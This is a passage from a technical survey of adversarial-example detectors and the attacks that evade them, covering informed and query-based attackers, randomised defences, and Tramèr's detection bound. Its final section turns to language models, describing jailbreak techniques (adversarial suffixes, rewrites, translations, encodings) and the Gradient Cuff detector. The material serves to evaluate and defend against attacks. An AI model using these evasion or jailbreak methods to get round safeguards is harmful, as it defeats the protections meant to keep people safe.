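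An attacker who is given full knowledge of a detector may still not use it well. Roth and colleagues' informed attacker knew as much as the later attackers who imitated natural logits, but did far worse. A table like this one can therefore show that a test was missing, but not that a test was strong enough.

### Why researchers assume an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner argue that researchers should show both that a detector catches existing attacks and that an attacker who knows about it can't evade it. Similarly, cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

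One reason for the rule is that designs are hard to keep secret. Researchers publish their detectors, and companies are likely to build on published work. Roth and colleagues released their code, as Carlini and Wagner ask all researchers to do. An employee or a supplier could also leak the design, and a leaked detector is much harder to replace than a leaked password.

The other reason is that attacks transfer between models, so an attacker often doesn't need the parts that stay secret. Carlini and Wagner tested this with Grosse and colleagues' extra-class detector. They split the MNIST training data in half and trained a protected network on each half. They then used one network's weights to make images that fooled it, and tried those images on the other network, where the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

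| Attacker on MNIST | Average $L_2$ change without the detector | Average $L_2$ change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the weights | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Has only a substitute network | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Keeping the weights secret more than doubled the change an attacker needed to make, whereas adding the detector increased it by only 4% to 10%. Most of the protection therefore came from hiding the classifier, which an operator could do without any detector. If the change had been limited to about 3, many attackers with the weights would probably have succeeded and most of those without them would have failed.

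Secrecy helped even less with other detectors. For the density estimate, which compares a picture's internal values with those of training pictures, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker 5% of the training data and the defender the rest. The attack still succeeded without larger changes to the pictures. When the attacker knew the classifier, 84% of pictures that evaded one copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector network also evaded another copy trained on different data. Making the errors more confident raised this to 98% but increased distortion by 28%.

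Carlini and Wagner also reason that if the fully informed attack fails, an attack with less knowledge will fail too. *Beware the Black-Box* disagrees, because a defence can hide or distort the gradients that informed attacks usually follow, and an attack that doesn't use those gradients may then succeed. Carlini and Wagner's reasoning holds for the best attack available to each attacker, since a fully informed attacker can always ignore some of what they know and use a substitute network. But researchers run only a few particular attacks, which may not include the best one, so tests with less informed attackers are useful even when full knowledge is the main concern.

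### Where weaker attackers are realistic

Assuming an informed attacker makes the most sense when a detector has to give a general guarantee. The operator of a specific system may reasonably assume a weaker one. The service might return only a label, limit the number of submissions and keep its weights private. Its attackers might be people who reuse published tools and move on to an easier target if those fail. A detector that stops them could be worth running even if an expert could defeat it.

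In spam filtering, an older example, a spammer may guess which features a filter looks for and then change or remove them. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, proposes adding randomness when training and using such a filter to make evasion harder. Yang reports that this made random forests more robust on spam and network-intrusion data.

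But a detection rate against one weak attacker is a poor guide to the rate against another. The attackers in GraN's tests know the classifier's weights but nothing about the detector, while a spammer may know that a filter exists but not have the weights. An operator who expects attackers without the weights needs tests against such attackers, and those tests are rare for the detectors in the table.

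### The log-odds test against attackers without the weights

*Beware the Black-Box* tests the log-odds detector against attackers who don't have the classifier's weights. They have some or all of the training data and use it to train a substitute network, so they don't rely on queries alone.

One attacker had all the training data and sent no queries. The others submitted their training pictures to the protected system and trained the substitute to reproduce the labels the system returned. They then altered each picture slightly, asked for new labels, and repeated this for four rounds. The set of pictures doubled with each round, so an attacker who started with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures needed about 400,000 labels, and one who started with 1% of the pictures needed about 4,000.

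Finally, the attackers ran standard attacks on the substitute and submitted the resulting pictures to the system. An attack succeeded if the system misclassified the picture and didn't reject it. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10 for untargeted MIM, the momentum version of BIM.

| Share of training data | Label queries? | Success without a defence | Success against the log-odds test |
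|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| 1% | Yes | 20.7% | 10.3% |
| 25% | Yes | 40.3% | 24.2% |
| 50% | Yes | 57.4% | 38.9% |
| 75% | Yes | 60.8% | 41.2% |
| 100% | Yes | 74.1% | 42.2% |

The log-odds test was one of two defences, out of nine, that reduced any attack's success on CIFAR-10 by more than 25 percentage points. For an attacker with all the training data, queries raised the success rate by 12.5 points against the plain network but by only 3.9 points against the one with the detector. *Beware the Black-Box* suggests that the detector deprives the attacker of training data, because it returns no label for a picture it rejects.

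However, the detector also reduced accuracy on natural pictures from 92.8% to 71.4%. If most of that loss came from false alarms, the detector was rejecting about 23% of the natural pictures that the classifier got right. Rejecting 23% of all pictures at random would have cut the strongest attacker's success from 74.1% to about 57%. The log-odds test cut it further, to 42.2%, but part of that reduction came simply from rejecting so many pictures.

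On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the detector was close to useless. It reduced accuracy on natural pictures by 18 points, but the attacker who sent no queries succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 64.9% without the defence. If we again assume that the lost accuracy came from false alarms, rejecting pictures at random at the same rate would have stopped more attacks.

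These results may not show the original detector at its best. Roth and colleagues' version lowered accuracy on natural images by only 0.2 points on their largest CIFAR-10 network. The version in *Beware the Black-Box* used a different network, and its thresholds came from attacks with about a sixth of Roth and colleagues' budget.

The attackers were also weaker than they could have been. They discarded every rejected picture, so their substitute model learned to imitate the classifier but not the detector. A partly informed attacker could also have built a substitute log-odds test and searched for pictures that passed it. *Beware the Black-Box* does not establish whether training on the rejected pictures would have helped.

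### Attackers who rely on queries alone

*Beware the Black-Box* leaves out attackers who only send queries, on the grounds that even a little randomness often stops them. An attacker who sees only labels usually starts with a picture that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. They then try small random changes to see which ones keep the wrong label, and use the results to choose a direction. If the labels at this point are partly random, the search moves in the wrong direction.

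Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a defence around this weakness. When the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold, the system adds random noise to all the class probabilities it returns. The classifier seldom has such low confidence on natural images, so the noise does little harm. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The defence cut the success rates of four attacks that use the probabilities from at least 96% to between 0% and 8%. Attacks that use only the labels failed completely.

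Aithal and Li ran the published attacks with their default settings, so the attacks didn't adjust to the noise. An attacker who noticed it could submit each picture many times and average the replies. With 100 replies, the standard deviation of the noise would fall from 0.1 to about 0.01. The attack would then need about 100 times as many queries, which might be enough protection if the operator limits them, but Aithal and Li assume that the attacker can make many queries. An attacker could also avoid the noise entirely by using a substitute network to build a picture that the substitute confidently misclassifies, then submitting only the finished picture.

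*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who adapts to a randomised defence. The attacker submits each probe several times and discards the probes that get inconsistent answers. This raised the attack's success measure by 16.7% compared with an attacker who trusted every answer. A randomised defence can therefore confuse an attacker who expects a fixed one, but repeated queries can reveal the randomness.

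### What secret random draws protect

A fully informed attacker may know everything about a randomised detector except the random draws it will make. These draws are the closest thing the detector has to a cryptographic key, but they protect it much less than a real key would, because a single altered picture can pass under almost every draw. Instead of guessing the next draw, the attacker can sample their own draws from the same distribution and search for a picture that does well on average, as Carlini and Wagner did against dropout.

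An attacker with a copy of the classifier and detector can also test a finished picture before submitting it, without the operator seeing. They can run it through both 100 times, with new random draws each time. If it passes every time, its true pass rate is probably above 97%, since a picture with a 97% pass rate would pass 100 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

Secret random draws still make an attack harder. Attacks on dropout, for example, needed larger changes. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tried to measure how much this secrecy helps. They made a second version of three randomised defences for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with each new version using the same noise every time. They attacked both versions of each defence with PGD, using full knowledge of the network.

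For two of the defences, fixing the noise made almost no difference. One was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. The fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more copies, and the original design used 100. The other defence adds noise and then nudges the picture to make it more typical under its model. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the voting and the nudging, which work equally well with fixed noise.

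The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. With random noise, it classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly. With one fixed noise pattern, accuracy fell to 67%, so the attack's success rate rose from 12% to 33%. The fixed version keeps 76% of the robustness, as Lucas and colleagues point out, but the near tripling of the attack's success rate is a real loss and suggests that random draws can matter. Their value seems limited, though, because switching between two fixed patterns brought accuracy back up to 83%, and cycling through three matched the random version.

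These defences are designed to classify attacked pictures correctly, whereas a detector only has to reject them. The experiments therefore don't show how much worse the dropout score or the log-odds test would perform with fixed draws.

### Why repeated submissions matter

Fresh random draws also create a weakness that a fixed detector doesn't have. If a fixed detector rejects a picture, it will reject the same picture every time. A randomised one might accept it on the next attempt. If a picture fools the system with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the draws are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in $n$ attempts is

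$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A picture that passes 5% of the time has a chance of $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, of passing at least once in 50 attempts. The table gives other cases.

| Pass rate on each attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | more than 99.9% |

Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't need gradients, a substitute network or any knowledge of the defence. They only need to recognise when they have succeeded, and the returned label is enough for that.

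To demonstrate the effect, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. They then calculated how often randomised smoothing would label an image correctly on every attempt in a series. This accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies in each vote, while the accuracy of the fixed version stayed the same. They tested classifiers, but the same calculation applies to detectors.

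The calculation needs the pass rate of one particular picture, not the detector's average miss rate. Suppose a randomised detector misses 5% of attacks on average. If every attacked picture has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, 50 attempts per picture will get about 92% of them through. But if 5% of the pictures always pass and the other 95% never do, 50 attempts will get only the same 5% through as a single attempt. A published detection rate of 95% fits both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to run the detector many times on each picture and report how the pass rates are distributed.

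Averaging over more draws usually brings a detector closer to the second case. For example, suppose a detector flags scores above 3, and an attacked picture's score on a single noisy draw has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 3. If the detector averages 16 draws and the averages follow a bell curve, the picture passes about 25% of the time, so at least one of 50 attempts is almost certain to succeed. With 256 draws, the number used in *Beware the Black-Box*, the picture passes about 0.4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds falls to about 17%. This takes 16 times as much computation for every picture, and it doesn't stop an informed attacker who finds a picture with an average score safely below 3.

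The operator's response to alarms matters just as much. A picture with a 5% pass rate triggers 19 alarms, on average, before it gets through. If the operator does nothing about them, the attacker can keep trying. If the operator blocks a sender after the first alarm, the attacker has a 5% chance with each account and needs 50 accounts for a 92% chance of getting the picture through. But this rule would also block many innocent users unless false alarms were very rare.

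### Would fixed draws be safer?

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness in defences whenever possible. For a detector, this would mean using the same noise patterns or the same set of dropped units for every picture, so an attacker could not get a rejected picture accepted by resubmitting it.

But fixed draws don't stop an attacker from submitting different pictures. If an attacker submits 50 altered pictures, each with a 5% chance of passing under a randomly chosen set of draws, the chance that at least one passes could again be as high as 92%. It would be lower if the pictures were similar, because they would tend to pass or fail together. Any picture that passed would pass every time, and other people could copy it, whereas with fresh draws it would still fail 95% of the time.

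A compromise is to compute the noise from the picture and a secret key. Identical pictures would then get identical noise, while an attacker without the key couldn't predict the noise for a new picture. But changing a single colour value by 1/255 would produce new noise, so the attacker could go back to trying repeatedly with almost no extra work. The operator would have to recognise near-copies of earlier submissions to prevent this.

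Fixed draws have a clearer advantage in testing, because random answers make it hard to tell whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the noise disrupted the search. Lucas and colleagues suggest that designers of randomised defences also publish a fixed version for others to attack. Researchers can then check a gradient attack against a brute-force search of a small slice of the space around each picture.

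Lucas and colleagues tried this check on a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. The brute-force search found 95% of the pictures known to be vulnerable, but a single run of PGD found 63%. On an unprotected network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The defence made adversarial inputs harder for PGD to find without removing them. Even a designer with full knowledge of the network would have overestimated the protection after running PGD only once.

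## Could a detector withstand a fully informed attacker?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a detector is secure, because a better attack may succeed. Tramèr proves that if a detector withstands every attack up to a given size, it can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack up to half that size. Researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build, so the proof gives a reason to doubt very high detection rates before anyone has designed an attack.

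### How a detector becomes a classifier

Suppose a classifier and its detector are together secure on a picture of a truck at distance $\epsilon$. This means they accept the original and label it "truck", and they either reject each altered version within $\epsilon$ of it or label that version "truck" too.

An attacker now changes the picture by at most $\epsilon/2$, and we want the right label without the option of rejecting. Tramèr's classifier works like this:

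1. Run the system on the altered picture. If the system accepts it, return the label.
2. If the system rejects it, search all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one for any that the system accepts.
3. Return that picture's label, or guess if the search finds nothing.

The search always finds a picture the system accepts, because the system accepts the original, which lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered picture. The search may stop at some other picture, but that picture is at most $\epsilon/2$ from the altered one, and so at most $\epsilon$ from the original. The system labels every picture it accepts in that range "truck", so the answer is right either way.

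Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but can correct only one.

The new classifier also keeps the system's accuracy under attack, and it is at least as accurate as the system on natural pictures. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover stickers placed on a picture, whose size is usually measured by counting adjacent pixels.

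Checking every possible picture is difficult because, at 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, so the number of pictures can have more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the pictures the detector accepts. If it found an accepted picture with the wrong label, that picture would be a successful attack on the detector.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects a picture if any other picture within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. It also rejects natural pictures that lie within $\epsilon/2$ of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on natural pictures can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

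### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the argument to check 14 published detectors. For each one, Tramèr subtracted the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This gives a cautious estimate of the combined accuracy, because the same picture may be subtracted twice. Tramèr then compared the estimate with the accuracy of the best available classifier at half the budget. The table shows the detectors mentioned in earlier sections.

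| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Claimed combined accuracy | Best classifier at half that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | $L_2$, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Dropout and density | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | $L_2$, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
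| Noise and gradient steps | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a more robust classifier than any Tramèr knew of. Either the designers had made an unreported breakthrough in robust classification, or their detectors were weaker than they seemed.

The log-odds test is one of the two exceptions, but a later attack by Tramèr and colleagues cut its detection rate to 0%, so passing this check means little. The 66% probably comes from the test's results against an informed attacker on the 7-layer network, where it missed 24.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of natural pictures, and the network's ordinary error rate was 6.2%. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves 66.5%, well below the 79% that would have raised suspicion. The headline result, against an unaware attacker, would have failed the check, since the same calculation for the largest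 network gives about 95%.

The check needs a false positive rate and a detection rate at the same threshold, so it can't be applied to GraN, for which Lust and Condurache reported only AUROC. It also treats a detector's result against a few fixed attacks as an estimate of its result against all attacks. The argument gives no reason to doubt a designer who claims only that the detector catches those particular attacks.

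A suspiciously high claim could still be true, because the implied classifier may take impossibly long to run, and robust classification may be easy with unlimited time. Tramèr doubts this, because the evidence suggests that researchers lack training data more than computing power. Classifiers trained on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of their training set but do much worse on new pictures. The argument builds a classifier from a finished detector without extra data, so if the claim were true, computation alone would make up for that shortage.

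### What changes if the detector is random

Tramèr proves the result for systems that always give the same answer to the same picture, and says it extends easily to randomised ones. The extension needs some care, though, when the attacker doesn't know the random draws.

A randomised detector could be secure in the sense that every altered picture has only a small chance of getting through with a wrong label. But the search in step 2 examines an enormous number of pictures. If it used the same draws for all of them, it could easily find one that those particular draws let through. Its choice of picture would then depend on the draws, whereas an attacker has to choose without seeing them.

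One solution is to use probabilities instead of single runs. For each picture in the search, the classifier computes the probability, over all possible draws, that the system accepts it with each label. It then returns the label with the highest probability across all the pictures. Suppose the system accepts the original as "truck" 95% of the time, and accepts no altered version within $\epsilon$ with any one wrong label more than 20% of the time. Every wrong label in the search then has a lower probability than "truck", so the classifier returns the right answer.

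Secret draws therefore don't exempt the dropout score or the log-odds test from the argument, though they do make the accuracy figure looser. If the system fails 5% of the time on average when the attacker chooses the best alteration of each picture, it can fail at least half the time on at most 10% of pictures. The new classifier can go wrong only on those pictures, so it could fail on up to 10% of all pictures.

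Whether randomness can make classifiers themselves more robust is a separate question, which Tramèr leaves open.

### Conditions that would guarantee detection

Roth and colleagues say that their log-odds test is guaranteed to be effective under certain conditions. Part of their reasoning holds for any attack. The network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer, so the log-odds between two classes depend on the features only along one direction, the difference between the two classes' weights. An attack that changes the predicted class must move the features in the direction that favours the new class, and the test measures whether noise moves them back.

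Reliable detection also depends on Roth and colleagues' premise that noise partly undoes an attack. The premise may hold for common attacks, but Tramèr's definition of a robust detector covers every altered picture within the budget, and both re-evaluations of the log-odds test found altered pictures for which the premise fails.

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, present a theorem with a similar gap. Their detector examines the embeddings of models such as CLIP. They assume that natural embeddings lie within $\alpha$ of some surface and that attacked ones lie more than $3\alpha$ away from it. Under these assumptions, they prove that an attacked embedding is farther, on average, from a random natural embedding than the original was.

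They justify the second assumption by modelling an attacker who makes the embeddings differ as much as possible from the natural distribution. An attacker trying to avoid the detector would do the opposite. The theorem also concerns average distances, so even if its assumptions hold, many attacked pictures could be closer to natural ones than some natural pictures are to each other.

### A guarantee from random smoothing

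Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies, can give a guarantee without any assumption about how the attacker behaves. Suppose that, when the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a picture, the network labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "truck", where $p$ is more than half. If an attacker moves the picture by an $L_2$ distance $d$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $d$ too. The move does the most damage if the network's "truck" region ends at a flat boundary and the attacker heads straight for it. Even then, the share of copies labelled "truck" falls only to

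$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. "Truck" therefore keeps its majority as long as $d$ is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58, even if the attacker knows every weight in the network. In practice the system estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies, so there is a small chance that a calculated $R$ is too large.

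Tramèr points out that a classifier with this kind of guarantee, such as a smoothed one, can also serve as a detector. The system rejects any picture whose $R$ is below a chosen value, say 0.58. If it accepts both an original and an altered version less than 1.16 away, the point halfway between them is less than 0.58 from each. That point must have the same label as both, so the attack has not changed the label.

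What steadiness under noise can prove depends on how strong the noise is compared with the change the attacker may make, which is why it can prove something here when it proved so little in the log-odds test. A budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ change of up to 1.74, which is more than 1.16, so a picture can be steady under this noise, have the wrong label and still be within the budget. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee, but the network also has to recognise natural pictures through it, and the detector rejects any that the network can't recognise reliably.

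Tramèr compares two other systems, whose robustness on CIFAR-10 was proved without smoothing. A classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a classifier with a detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. So a detector can withstand a fully informed attacker, and being able to reject pictures roughly doubles the budget a system can handle at similar accuracy. But these proofs cover well under half of the pictures, far below the detection rates of 95% or more that designers have often reported.

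### Tests from 2026

Four detectors were published in 2026 with tests in which the attacker targets the detector as well as the model. The table gives the main results.

| Detector | What it measures | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | Spread of a batch's internal features, and their response to noise | The classifier and the statistic | Flags 81.8% of batches of 10 and 99.8% of batches of 20 |
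| GeoDetect | Distances between an embedding and a batch of natural ones | The model, the type of detector and its score, but not the batch used in the test | AUROC of 0.50–0.74 or 0.32–0.95, depending on the distance measure |
| Verifier | A second network's confidence in the classifier's answer | Both networks | Catches 39–47% of $L_\infty$ attacks at 5% false positives |
| GraphRectify | A learned score from features at four depths | The classifier and the detector | Average AUROC of 0.877 |

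All of these results come from the designers' own attacks, and none of the four papers reports an independent re-test. Given what happened to the log-odds test and the combined detector, these results are better treated as upper limits on performance against an informed attacker.

### USAD judges batches of pictures

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids Tramèr's argument by addressing an easier problem. Its detector tests whether a batch of incoming pictures differs from a reference set of clean ones. It doesn't identify which pictures are attacks, so nobody could use it to build a classifier in the way Tramèr describes.

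USAD combines two statistics to compare a batch of incoming pictures with a reference set. The first measures the difference in how spread out the network's features are in the two sets. For the second, USAD adds Gaussian noise to each picture many times, records how the picture's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the sets. It then repeatedly shuffles the pictures between the sets, recalculates the combined score each time, and raises an alarm if the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches, provided that they resemble the reference set. Harmless changes in the incoming pictures can also trigger an alarm.

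Zhou and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 4/255, using a version of PGD designed to lower the score as well. The detector caught every batch of 10 made with ordinary PGD and 81.8% of those made with the informed attack. When each statistic was used alone and attacked directly, the feature spread caught 18.6% of batches of 10 and the noise statistic caught 38.8%. Making both statistics look normal at once is apparently hard, although Yu and colleagues had said much the same about their two criteria before a better attack satisfied both.

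Attackers can also hide among ordinary users. When only 10 of the 50 pictures in a batch were attacks, USAD flagged 35% of batches, even though the attacker used ordinary PGD. The feature spread alone flagged 77.8%, the highest rate of any statistic, but it also fails most badly against an informed attacker. A real attacker could combine this dilution with evasion.

### GeoDetect against an attacker who knows the score

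Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested two versions of GeoDetect on CLIP and similar models. One uses the average distance to the ten nearest natural embeddings, and the other uses LID. The attacker could compute the score but had to develop the attack on a different batch of natural images from the one used in the final test.

That secret gave little protection. On the Flickr30k collection of captioned photographs, the nearest-neighbour version's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.612 for one CLIP model, and from 0.998 to 0.514, close to guessing, for ALBEF, a model that merges picture and text more closely. LID did better on the COCO collection, where its AUROC was at least 0.838. But on Flickr30k its AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.316 for the same CLIP model, which means it usually rated attacked pictures as more normal than natural ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect "remains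 robust", which is hard to reconcile with these results.

Detection sometimes improved under the informed attack. For one attack on ALBEF, the AUROC of the LID version rose from 0.743 to 0.898. An informed attacker could have used the ordinary attack, so the informed attack should be no easier to detect. Either the search for an evasive picture worked badly or the rise came from a change in settings, since the informed test on ALBEF used reference batches half the size of those in the ordinary test.

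### What makes the verifier work

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier on attacks against both the classifier and a second network. Its score is 1 minus the probability that the second network gives to the classifier's answer, and each class has its own threshold. Their main idea was to generate training attacks whose internal values, which they call signatures, resemble those of the target class.

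The paper's own experiments suggest that signatures don't help detection. Without signatures, the verifier's AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.791 to 0.832, although it was less accurate on clean images. Training on attacks aimed at the verifier mattered much more. Without that training, AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.010 in one comparison, and 99.8% of attacks got through.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier gets 7.0% of natural pictures wrong, the detector wrongly flags 5.6%, and 57.2% of successful PGD attacks get through. By Tramèr's sum, these rates leave a combined accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. This claim is modest enough to be believable, though even 30% may be too high, because the attacks had to reach a particular wrong class, and an attacker who would accept any wrong class has more ways to succeed. The adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison got 59% of pictures right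 at 10/255, a larger budget, without rejecting any. The verifier may still suit an operator who can't replace an existing classifier.

### A warning sign in GraphRectify's results

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's GraphRectify condenses the classifier's features at four depths into four lists of 128 numbers. It then measures how similar the lists are to one another. A small network uses the lists and their similarities to estimate the probability that the picture is an attack.

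The designers attacked the detector with four methods, all of which tried to fool the classifier and the detector at once with perturbations of at most 8/255. The results are averages over three datasets.

| Attack | Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Version of C&W | 40 | 0.885 |
| Version of APGD | 100 | 0.912 |

The longer the attack ran, the easier it was to detect, whereas a search that was effective at evading the detector should do better with more steps. The attacks also differ in other ways, but the pattern may come from how they combine the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Most of them reward fooling the classifier with its cross-entropy loss, which can keep growing as the classifier becomes more confident in its error. The penalty for being detected can't fall below zero, so once the detector rates a picture as almost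 certainly clean, further evasion adds little to the attack's score. Extra steps may therefore mostly increase the classifier's confidence, which could make the picture easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected a similar imbalance in the original attack on Yu and colleagues' detector.

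## Do the same statistics flag adversarial text and prompts?

An attacker can shift every pixel of a photograph by a small amount, such as 8/255, but language models read text as tokens (words or parts of words), which have to be replaced, added or deleted whole. Text therefore has no natural perturbation budget. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead counts a text as adversarial if the classifier's answer changes while the text still passes chosen checks, such as a test for similar meaning. Random noise also has to take another form in text, such as hiding a few words.

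An attacker who jailbreaks a chatbot also has a different goal, which is to get an answer that the model should refuse. The attacker may rewrite the whole request to get it. There may be no harmless original to compare the prompt with, because the request was harmful from the start.

### Confident attacks on text classifiers

Yin and colleagues found that text detectors, like many image detectors, worked well mainly against borderline errors. They therefore continued each attack until the classifier gave the wrong class a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 on one dataset). On average, the classifier was then about as confident on attacked texts as on natural ones.

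Their own detector, ADDMU, combines two kinds of randomised inference:

1. Run the classifier 10 times with dropout and compute the variance of the class probabilities, much as in Feinman and colleagues' score.
2. Make 100 copies of the text, hiding between 10% and 40% of the tokens at random, and run the classifier on each without dropout. Average the probability that the copies take away from the original answer, $1 - p_y$.
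3. For each score, find the share of clean texts that score at least as high. Call these shares $q_m$ and $q_d$.
4. Flag the text if the product $q_m q_d$ is below a threshold.

For example, if 5% of clean texts have at least as much dropout variance as the text being tested, and 20% lose at least as much probability when words are hidden, the product of the two fractions is 0.01. If the two scores were independent, about 5.6% of clean texts would have a product that low. A text can therefore look suspicious even if neither score is extreme.

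The table gives detection rates at a 10% false positive rate for TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. The classifier is BERT, a language model from 2018. SST-2 contains sentences labelled as positive or negative, and AGNews contains news items sorted by topic. RDE is an earlier detector that measures how closely BERT's internal values for a text match those typical of the predicted class.

| Detector | SST-2, ordinary attack | SST-2, confident attack | AGNews, ordinary attack | AGNews, confident attack |
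|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% | 31.2% | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| RDE | 62.9% | 31.9% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% | 99.2% | 97.5% |

Yin and colleagues are too harsh in describing the older detectors as worse than random guessing on confident attacks. They compare F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and assume that guessing would score 50%. A detector that guessed at a 10% false positive rate would score only about 17%, while RDE scored 45% on SST-2.

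ADDMU's detection rate against confident attacks ranged from 34.9% to 97.5% across four attacks and four datasets. On AGNews, hiding words alone caught 98.9% of ordinary TextFooler attacks, compared with 82.0% for dropout. On SNLI, where the classifier judges how two sentences are related, dropout did better, at 65.1% compared with 59.6% for hiding words.

Some of the texts ADDMU missed hadn't fooled the classifier, because the attack had changed their sentiment and the new answer was right. When people relabelled the SST-2 texts altered by another attack, BAE, they found that 59.7% of those ADDMU had missed now expressed the opposite sentiment. In one, BAE had replaced "bright" with "bad". Pixel changes of 8/255 rarely change an image's correct label.

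ADDMU runs the classifier 110 extra times per text, or 35 on SNLI. Its designers call it unsupervised, but they used attacked texts to choose its settings. The attacks raised the classifier's confidence but were not designed to lower either uncertainty score, so they represent an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

### Gradient Cuff measures how firmly a chatbot complies

A chatbot chooses each token partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use this randomness to detect jailbreaks. Their detector works like this:

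1. Send the prompt to the model $N$ times. Compute $f$, the share of replies that contain no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".
2. Reject the prompt if $f$ is below 0.5.
3. Otherwise, draw a random vector $u_i$, multiply it by a small number $\mu$ and add the result to the embedding of every token in the prompt. Sample $N$ new replies and compute $f$ again. Do this for $P$ random vectors.
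4. Estimate the gradient of $f$ from the changes, and reject the prompt if its norm exceeds a threshold.

The estimate is

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{f(e + \mu u_i) - f(e)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

where $e$ stands for the prompt's embeddings. Backpropagation can't compute this gradient, because sampling a reply and checking it for a phrase are not smooth operations. Hu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.02. If the model answers a prompt in eight of ten samples but in only three after a random shift, that shift contributes $-0.5/0.02 = -25$ times its vector. If the model answers every time, with or without the shifts, the estimated norm is zero.

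Although this is a gradient norm, it behaves much like a noise test. Random vectors are almost perpendicular in an embedding space with thousands of dimensions, so the norm is roughly proportional to the square root of the summed squared changes in $f$. It is also large when the model is undecided. With ten replies and a true answer rate of one half, two estimates of $f$ typically differ by about 0.22 from sampling alone, and dividing by 0.02 raises this to 11. The detector may therefore flag a prompt that the model nearly refuses even if the shifts have no effect, just as GraN's norm rises when a classifier is unsure.

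Hu and colleagues tested two models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-V1.5, on 100 harmful requests. They disguised each request with six published attacks, including odd-looking suffixes, fluent rewrites, translations and encoded text. The table gives the average share of attacks refused, with false positive rates in brackets.

| Model | First check only | Both checks, 1% target | Both checks, 5% target |
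|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 69.8% (1.2%) | 79.7% (1.2%) | 88.3% (2.2%) |
| Vicuna | 29.6% (0.8%) | 53.6% (1.0%) | 74.3% (3.4%) |

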